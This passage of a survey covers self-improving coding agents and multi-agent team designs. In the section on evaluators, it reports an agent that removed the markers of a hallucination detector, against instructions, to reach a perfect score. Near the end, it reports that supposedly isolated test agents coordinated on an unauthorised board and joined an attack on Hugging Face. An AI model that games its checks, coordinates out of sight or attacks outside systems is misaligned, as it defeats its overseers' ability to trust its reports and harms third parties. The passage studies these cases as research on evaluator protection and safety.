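Zhang and colleagues also put other models into the first harness and into the best one that the DGM had found:

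| Benchmark | Model | First harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The harness from the SWE-bench run clearly helped both of the new models it was tested with. The harness from the Polyglot run raised the Claude models' scores by only about 1 point, compared with 16.5 points for o3-mini, the model it had developed with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the initial harness than o3-mini did with the best one, so the changes may have made up for weaknesses that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not. Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot results hardly support this. The model in such an agent can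 be replaced and everything will still run, but the harness may lose nearly all its benefit.

Harnesses also carried over between benchmarks, again unequally. The harness from the SWE-bench run raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the one from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. The researchers moved the whole harness in all these tests, so the results do not show whether a single component, such as the text-replacement tool, would help a different agent.

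### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could not change its archive, its rule for choosing parents or the instructions for diagnosing failures. It also relied on the assumption that agents get better at modifying themselves as they get better at their tasks. This makes sense for programming tasks, but learning to judge research papers does not teach an agent to edit code.

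*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent is told where to find the code and earlier results and how many rounds remain, and it may change any part of the code.

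The researchers tried this on two kinds of task at once. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper on AI. In the other, it wrote reward functions, formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds:

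| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM that researchers adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent's zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. It scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, whereas tossing a coin would give the right decision about half the time. A large part of the gain therefore came from learning the format.

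Hyperagents had higher medians than the adapted DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. So an improvement procedure that could rewrite itself did about as well as one that people had tailored to the tasks. On programming, where the DGM's assumption holds, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM had, from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

Some of the changes were for keeping records. One meta agent wrote a component that recorded every version's score and compared the average of the latest five with that of the previous five. Another kept written notes on what had gone wrong. It noted that version 55 had the highest accuracy on papers, 63%, but rejected too many, while version 64 was more balanced. It later noted that a correction had gone too far, because the newest version accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The meta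 agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

### Moving the meta agent to a new subject

If the meta agents had learned something general about improving programs, they should also be useful for a task they had never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the grading of solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and let them modify the task agent for 50 rounds while the meta agent stayed fixed. They also transferred each part without the other. The table gives the median gain in test score:

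| | First task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| First meta agent | 0 | 0.100 |
| Transferred meta agent | 0.620 | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The transferred meta agent worked in a new subject with a task agent it had not developed with, while the rest of the system stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence from these systems that a self-written component is replaceable. In the same experiment, meta agents from the adapted DGM produced no gain.

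The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the task agents again started from zero due to not producing answers in the right format. The benefit also seems to be mainly speed. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from scratch and could keep modifying their meta agents reached 0.610, while those that started from the transferred versions reached 0.640, which was not a reliable difference. A human-designed grader scored 0.670. Using this grader as the task agent and adding a transferred meta agent raised the score to 0.700.

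A system that gets better at improving itself could in principle make each round of improvement more productive than the last. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish this. The language model, the tasks and the tests were fixed, and the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments.

### Changes without benchmark scores

Most of the DGM's cost comes from testing. A single evaluation on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Ren and colleagues asked whether an agent could improve without running such tests between changes. Their method, ELITE, works as follows:

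1. The language model studies the agent's code and proposes seven focused changes, each of which addresses a specific limitation.
2. It makes each change in a separate copy of the agent.
3. An ordinary program discards any copy that does not compile, load or pass some basic checks.
4. The model reads the code of the remaining copies, looks for changes that overlap or conflict, and rewrites a compatible selection of them as one new version.
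5. The new version replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, including short trials of its tool calls and main program. Otherwise the old version stays.

None of these steps measures whether the agent solves more tasks. Ren and colleagues compared the method with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which, as Zhou and colleagues explain, uses the scores of a version's descendants to decide which branches to pursue. All three started from the same agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, to guide their search. The researchers then tested the final agents on the same 60 tasks and on samples of two other benchmarks. The scores are averages over three runs:

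| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The DGM gained 26.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks guided it, and nothing on the other two benchmarks. ELITE received no scores from SWE-bench Pro, yet it also gained far more there (25.6 points) than on the other two (9.3 and 5.3 points). Adaptation to the guiding tasks therefore cannot be the main reason for the uneven gains. Changes to the harness evidently make more difference on SWE-bench Pro. Adaptation might still explain why the DGM gained nothing on the other two benchmarks while ELITE improved on both.

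Another possible explanation is that ELITE searched more than the DGM. The reported rates and times imply that ELITE made about 80 modifications per run and the DGM only about 25, whereas the DGM made 80 in its original experiments. A longer DGM run might have done better on all three benchmarks, though it would also have cost more.

### One change or many

Ren and colleagues later tested the seven copies from the first successful round of one ELITE run. Before that round, the agent had solved 60% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Six of the copies, each with a single focused change, solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh solved 3.3%. The merged version solved 81.7%.

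The six successful changes each added about 17 to 23 points. If these gains had added up, the total would have been well over 100%. The changes must have helped with many of the same tasks, so almost any one of them would have produced most of the first round's gain. Four more accepted versions raised the score by only 5 points in total, and it fell twice along the way.

Combining changes may matter more for tasks outside the main benchmark. In one variant, the researchers tested the seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in every round and kept the best copy instead of merging them. This variant scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot, both lower than the merged agents' scores. The researchers ran it only once, so the differences on Verified and Polyglot could be due to chance.

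In one merger, a change from one copy let the agent read a command's complete output, and a change from another reported the command's exit status, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. Both changes affected the same tool, so the model had to write new code that did both. Building the changes separately first seems to have helped, since that approach averaged 76.1% over the three benchmarks, compared with 72.1% for a variant that made all seven proposed changes at once.

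ELITE also improved a different agent, mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the other two benchmarks. The improvement method therefore works on more than one harness, but these results don't show that a tool written for one harness would work in another.

### Searching with fixed slots

A designer can instead define an agent's parts in advance and search only for what to put in them. AgentSquare uses four slots, for planning, reasoning, memory and tool use. As in Takahashi's search through modules, the less the slots affect each other, the fewer combinations the search has to test.

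The slots need a common interface, with every planner accepting the same kind of input and producing the same kind of output, which makes the parts replaceable by design. A researcher can measure what a new planner contributes by swapping it in and leaving the other three parts unchanged, which the DGM's family tree does not allow. The parts can still affect each other in ways the interface does not cover. For example, a planner that writes longer plans leaves less room in the model's context for material from memory.

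Fixed slots also limit what the search can find. The DGM's text-replacement tool would fit in the tool slot. But making several attempts and choosing the best affects how the whole agent runs, so it doesn't fit in any single slot. The notes that hyperagents kept on earlier versions are part of the procedure that modifies the agent, and the four slots don't cover that procedure.

ELITE has no slots, so its model must work out each time which changes can be combined. In one run, the merged versions used the main idea of 25 of 41 eligible proposals. A standard interface would save some of this work, but only for changes that stay within the boundaries the designer chose.

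### Why the evaluator is different

The evaluator is the component that decides which changes are good. If a tool is faulty, the agent's score will probably fall and the search will favour other versions. But a faulty evaluator can give a worse agent a higher score, and the search will then build on that agent, so the fault can affect every later choice.

Zhang and colleagues documented such a case when they used the DGM to stop a model from inventing tool results. In long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote what looked like a command and its output, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the harness added special markers to its record whenever the agent really used a tool, and a separate program searched the model's own text for those markers. Any marker found there meant the model was imitating a tool call.

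The maximum score was 2. One line of agents reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, including better records of tool use and the removal of invented results. Another agent reached 2.0 after only two changes by replacing the markers with a different record format, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer find them. A search guided only by the score would have ranked this agent above the one that improved legitimately.

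The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and report that such cheating was more common when the code was not hidden. But the detector depended on markers produced by code the agents could edit. Protecting the evaluator therefore means protecting everything it relies on, including the logs it reads. Keeping the final test tasks secret, as in the hyperagent experiments, doesn't solve this, because an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the tests that guide its development.

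Earlier systems often used a person as the evaluator. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Benchmarks can evaluate changes repeatedly without human fatigue, but they cover only what their designers thought to measure.

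ELITE also has an evaluator, but it uses no benchmark scores. Basic checks reject broken programs, and the language model assesses the rest by reading the code. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the checks, the average score fell to 52.0%, below the first agent's 62.7%. The checks are essential, but they only show that a program runs. The model has to predict which changes will help, and it may miss faults that would be obvious in use.

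A fixed evaluator can become too easy as agents improve, which is a reason to let it change too. Ren and colleagues mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), a system in which the evaluation criteria develop along with the agents during the search. Changing the criteria makes progress harder to measure. If one version scores 80% on an old test and its successor scores 60% on a new one, the successor may be worse, or the new test may be harder. Changing the evaluator only at set checkpoints would help, because all versions between two checkpoints would take the same test, and older versions could take the new test at the next checkpoint.

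Someone or something must still decide whether the new evaluator is better than the old one. A meta agent can be judged by the scores of the task agents it produces, but an evaluator cannot be judged by the scores it gives, since the most generous one would win. Judging an evaluator requires an outside standard, such as human judgement or a test that the system cannot change. Zhang and colleagues kept the tests fixed in *Hyperagents* partly for safety, and the DGM's designers suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and stop it.

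### Logs, forks and rollback

The DGM's comparison runs give a rough idea of how much rollback (returning to an earlier version after a bad change) helps. In the run without an archive, every change built on the latest working version, so an agent that had become a worse programmer had to repair itself. In the run that always started from the best version so far, the agent could discard a bad change, and it scored 16 to 17 points higher on both benchmarks. The full DGM, which sometimes returned to versions that were not the best, scored another 8 to 10 points higher.

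The idea is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues' survey of self-improving agents describes Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s. The algorithm backtracks through a system's changes to itself and undoes any not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

Going back to an earlier version is harder when an agent has been working for a long time, because its rules, memory and unfinished tasks change as it runs. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that addresses this by keeping everything in one log. Each entry, or event, records what happened, which component did it and which earlier event caused it. Nothing in the log can be deleted or changed. The system works out the agent's current state by going through the log from the beginning, which is called replay.

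Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so rerunning an agent usually does not reproduce the same state. ActiveGraph therefore stores every answer from a model or tool and reuses it in replay. It can also compare a replay with the original run event by event and report the first difference.

The log makes it possible to fork a run, which means copying it up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. For example, someone could test a different setting from step 150 of an agent's 200-step run. The fork would reuse the stored answers for the first 149 steps and need new model calls only for the rest. In a demonstration that produced research reports on three companies for investors, the log contained 671 events, including 103 model calls. Every statement in the reports could be traced to the model call and the document behind it.

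If the log also contains an agent's rules, any change to them is recorded as an event. People could then see when the agent changed itself and restore its earlier state. The agent could also try out a change in a fork and compare the result with the original run. Nakajima presents this as a possibility he has not evaluated. He did not build a self-improving agent, and the demonstration used recorded answers.

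A forked run and an original run may differ only because the model happened to answer differently, so a fair comparison would need several runs of each. A fork from step 150 also can't show how the change would have affected the first 149 steps. Nakajima points out that a tool's effects on the outside world are real the first time it runs. Restoring an earlier state does not unsend an email, though the log can record that the agent sent it.

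Rollback also helps only after a person or an automated check has detected the harm. The agent that removed the markers had a perfect score, so a system that undid changes only when the score fell would have kept that change.

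## Systems of interacting agents in tests and in use

The self-rewriting agents in these experiments mostly worked alone. Designers also build systems of several agents that divide up a task and send each other messages. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed that a mind similarly consists of many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on other agents. One chooses a place for the tower, one adds blocks, and one decides when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on other agents to find a block, pick it up and put it down.

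Minsky's agents are extremely specialised. An agent that can only pick up a block cannot build a tower, so a child's skill at building towers must come from how the agents work together. An agent in a current AI system usually runs on a complete language model that could attempt the whole task alone, so experiments have to show what the other agents add.

### Copies of one model

A team may consist of a planner, a programmer and a critic that all use the same language model with different instructions. Each agent has its own context and can use information from another's only if a message passes it on, so the agents are encapsulated in Fodor's sense. A designer can also rewrite the critic's instructions without changing the planner's. But all three depend on the same weights, so they may overlook the same errors.

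Shared mistakes make the extra agents less useful. Suppose three agents answer a question, each is right 70% of the time, and the team takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three copies of an agent are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 70% of the time, and two of the copies are useless. Real copies usually share only some of their mistakes, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time.

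A single agent can also benefit from this randomness if it answers a question several times and takes the most common answer. Researchers therefore need to compare a team with repeated answers from one agent to find out whether communication helps.

### Debating and voting

Many studies have compared a team with a single agent that answers only once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies of teams and found 123 comparisons in which the team beat a single answer and repeated answers from one agent were also tested. In 53 of them, the team had no advantage over the repeated answers.

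One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a vote on the answers they gave before the debate would have reached 74.7%. The debate therefore made the result worse, though it looks like a benefit when compared with a single answer.

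Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of this effect. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round of debate. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer, and *b* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. The round then changes *p* by

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

If *a* is 20%, *b* is 10% and 80% of the agents start out right, the change is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04, so the share falls to 76%. With these values of *a* and *b*, debate helps only if fewer than two thirds of the agents are right at the start. The model assumes that an agent's chance of switching does not depend on how many others disagree with it, which is probably unrealistic. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views.

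Debate also uses many tokens, because the agents have to read each other's answers. Suppose a question and an answer are equally long. Five agents that debate for two rounds write ten answers, and before the second round each agent reads the other four agents' answers, which makes 20 readings in all. This reading uses as many tokens as another ten questions with their answers, so a single agent could answer about 20 times with the tokens used by the whole debate.

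### What messages can add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a single agent should do well when it has all the relevant information. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Information theory then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. For example, a summary of a contract cannot reveal more about the contract than the full text does. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*.

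Unlike an ideal reader, a real language model overlooks things in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the text first may do better in practice. The inequality also doesn't rule out that agents reason better by exchanging messages, since a model with limited computing power can get more out of the same text by working on it longer.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction with questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the debate team averaged 37.0% correct answers and the single agent 29.0%, across four models and two sets of questions. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debate team 38.0%. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget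 above 100 tokens.

The results varied between models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, two of the teams answered 66.0% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the single agent. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's controls did not enforce the budget properly. The single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its limit, whereas the teams produced more visible reasoning through their separate calls. The teams may therefore have had an advantage unrelated to communication.

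Messages can help when each agent has different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which three agents each know one binary digit and must work out whether the number of 1s is odd. An agent can't infer anything about the answer from one or two digits, but can work it out from all three. In practice, agents also have to recognise what the others need to know and use what they receive. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different pieces of evidence about a question with four possible answers, debate did better than a comparison that used less computation, but worse than random guessing. It also did worse than a control in which the messages did not match the problem. The experiment used only one openly available model, so other models might do better.

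### Four kinds of team

Agents in practical use also search the web, run programs and react to the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of such tasks. With the same tools and task instructions, they compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
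- In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, gives work to three others, the workers, and checks and combines their results.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds without a leader.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other messages.

The table gives the average share of tasks solved:

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
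|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Bugs in software projects | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
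| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

A team of agents helps if the task is, in Simon's terms, nearly decomposable. The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, and none had to wait for the others. But crafting depends on a fixed order of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks in the right pattern and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the third did anything useful, and the messages used up part of the budget.

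Kim and colleagues say all the systems had the same token budget, but some of their other figures conflict with this. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while the three kinds of team that communicated took between 26 and 44. The single agent also solved about three to five times as many tasks per 1,000 tokens as those teams, with nearly the same average success rate, so the teams must have used more tokens. This makes the teams' losses more convincing, because they did worse despite the extra computation, but it weakens the evidence for their gain in financial analysis, since a single agent with more turns might also have found more of the relevant documents.

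The results for software and command-line work are less certain than the others, because each model and design had only 20 of those tasks.

### Whether strong agents need a team

Kim and colleagues' best-known claim is that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This fits the results for crafting and software bugs, but not the small gain in office work. If the claim is right, teams of agents should become less useful as models improve.

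The researchers call this ceiling their most robust finding, but their statistics support a weaker claim. All 260 scores come from six sets of tasks, and scores on the same tasks are not independent evidence. Their formula represents the ceiling with a term that makes the benefit of extra agents shrink as the single agent's score rises. When the researchers allowed for the lack of independence, this term was no longer significant (p = 0.105). One result that remained significant (p = 0.004) was that systems do better where the single agent does better, but this would be true even without a ceiling, because some tasks are easier.

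Their formula was also meant to predict the best design for a new case, and it did so in 87% of the cases held back from the original data. But when they tried three newer models on web research, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, and each time a centralised or decentralised team did better. Two of these models, from Google's Gemini 3.0 series, gained 14 points from the best team, while GPT-5.2 gained 3. Alone, the Gemini models had solved only 34% and 36% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 45%. This fits the idea of a ceiling but is very little evidence for it.

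### How errors reach the final answer

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures are estimates of how much extra work errors caused, based on records of the runs, and not of how much more often the teams failed. Independent teams failed 63.0% of their tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. The other teams failed about as often as single agents.

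The factor for independent teams cannot reflect errors that spread from one agent to another, because those agents exchange no messages. Kim and colleagues explain it by the lack of any check between an agent's mistake and the final answer. They also counted several kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent team | Decentralised team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
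| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Missing information from earlier steps | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failures of coordination | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

An orchestrator or a debate can catch mistakes that a team of independent agents would miss. But communication can also cause new mistakes, such as when an agent misunderstands a message or two agents disagree about who should do what. These failures were most common in hybrid teams (12.4%), which have the most communication channels. Hybrid teams also made more numerical errors (26.4%) than single agents, because rounding errors in one agent's work passed to the next.

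Centralised teams made fewer errors of the first three kinds than single agents, but solved about the same share of tasks on average (46.3% compared with 46.6%). Perhaps coordination overhead cancelled out the benefit of the checks. After allowing for other differences between designs, such as the number of turns, Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of error amplification on success, so a design that contains errors well does not necessarily perform better.

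### Replacing the model behind one agent

Teams of agents allow a direct test of whether a part is replaceable, because an experimenter can easily change the model behind just one agent. Kim and colleagues did this on the web research tasks, in what they call a preliminary investigation. They started with teams in which every agent used GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and put a weaker model from the same company (GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.0 Flash) in some of the positions:

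| Team | Stronger model only | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, centralised | 34% | 21% (orchestrator) | 19% (workers) |
| Google, centralised | 37% | 23% (orchestrator) | 18% (workers) |
| OpenAI, decentralised | 50% | 56% (one of three agents) | 51% (two of three) |
| Google, decentralised | 43% | 47% (one of three agents) | 37% (two of three) |

Replacing only the orchestrator lowered the centralised teams' scores by 13 or 14 points. The decentralised teams scored 4 and 6 points higher when one of their three agents became weaker, but with only 100 tasks, these gains could easily be chance. All three agents in a debate do the same job, so the other two can make up for a weak one, while a centralised team has no other agent to make up for a weak orchestrator.

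A weaker replacement may do harm simply because it is weaker, so another of Kim and colleagues' tests, in which both models were strong, is more informative. A centralised team that used only Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37% of the tasks, and one that used only GPT-5 solved 34%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the orchestrator and GPT-5 models were the workers, the team solved 17%. If each team attempted all 100 tasks, the 20-point difference between this team and the all-Gemini team is too large to be chance. GPT-5 was a capable worker under a GPT-5 orchestrator, so the problem was probably how the two models worked together. They may, for example, have followed different conventions for requests or reports, although Kim and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

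The agents use ordinary language as their interface, which every model can read and write, but the result suggests that a common language is not enough to make agents replaceable.

The results for Anthropic's models were less clear. When the older Sonnet 3.7 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the orchestrator, the team scored 42%. Kim and colleagues compare this with 43% for the original team in one place and with 32% in another, so the replacement either made almost no difference or helped considerably.

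### Why teams fail

Average scores do not reveal what goes wrong inside a team. The failure study that most later work builds on came from Mert Cemri and colleagues in 2025. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, they analysed more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular frameworks, software for building teams of agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies the same scheme, gives examples of each:

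| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or role, or the system has no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | A conversation starts over, drifts away from the task, or an agent ignores what another told it |
| Checking of results | No agent checks the result, or the check is wrong |

The second category concerns coupling between agents. Many failures in the other two categories could also happen to a single agent, so when a team fails, the cause is not necessarily how its agents interact.

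The frequency of each kind of failure varies greatly between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed runs of three systems. In AutoGen-Code, which writes programs, 48% of the failures were incorrect code and 34% were mistakes in dividing up the task. None of RCLAgent's failures came from dividing up the task wrongly; 53% came from missing a critical trace and 42% from errors in querying measurements. In SWE-Agent, which repairs software, 46% were incorrect code, and the rest were mistakes in finding or editing the right place. The percentages suggest that the paper examined only a few dozen failures in each system, but the differences are large.

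Later studies have found failures that do not fit Cemri and colleagues' scheme. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub while building and maintaining such systems. It sorted them into 65 types, and 63% of the failures belonged to types with no counterpart among the original 14. A closer look at 50 of the failures put the share at 78%, but the two methods agreed on only 36 of them, so the exact figure is uncertain. The older scheme still makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. It draws on records of runs, whereas the newer study includes problems that arise when people connect a system to other software or update it. Anyone who replaces a part will meet problems like these.

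*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that act for different people and each keep their own private information. Some of the failures Cemri and colleagues describe, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur in such a group. Others may not be failures in this setting. For example, a buyer's agent serves the buyer well by withholding the highest price the buyer would pay, but a scheme for agents with a common goal might count this as a failure to share information.

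These studies classify failures better than they explain them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because several causes may interact. To find out which cause mattered, researchers would have to rerun the task with one agent or message changed, as Nakajima describes with forks of a logged run.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

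In these experiments, the designers decided which agents could communicate, but agents can also become connected without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

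The 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs. OpenAI intended the entry for every pair to be zero in a table like Simon's, with a row and a column for each agent. But a single board that all the agents could use was enough to connect every pair. Designing the agents to be separate therefore did not guarantee that they would be separate in operation, because the board coupled them outside the planned interface, as the boiler couples the dishwasher and the shower.

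Such coupling makes it harder to learn from tests. The 1,200 runs would have been separate pieces of evidence about how the model behaves if the agents had been isolated, but because they could read each other's messages, one agent's idea could influence hundreds of others. Testing one agent alone would also not have shown how it responds to such messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had already warned that a system of agents may fail in ways that its members do not, because interaction can make known failures more common and create new ones. Carlsmith is concerned about an extreme case of this, in which parts come to pursue a goal together without anyone planning it.

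The incident does not show how often unplanned coupling occurs. It involved one company and an unusual test, in which the agents were supposed to look for weaknesses in computer systems.

### Who changes the components

In systems now in use, AI models write much of the code, but people still direct most of the work. The available figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2026) states in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

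This figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what it should do. If an engineer specifies a new memory system and approves the code Claude writes for it, all of that code counts as Claude's. A second figure comes closer to measuring control. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them, so the growth may be more reliable than the exact share.

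In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

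Like the self-improvement in Drexler's model, this counts as self-modification only if one treats a company's people and AI models as a single system. Ren and colleagues note in their survey of self-improving agents that changes to a harness are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. A company that automates both kinds of work would therefore have more chances to correct a bad tool than a bad model.
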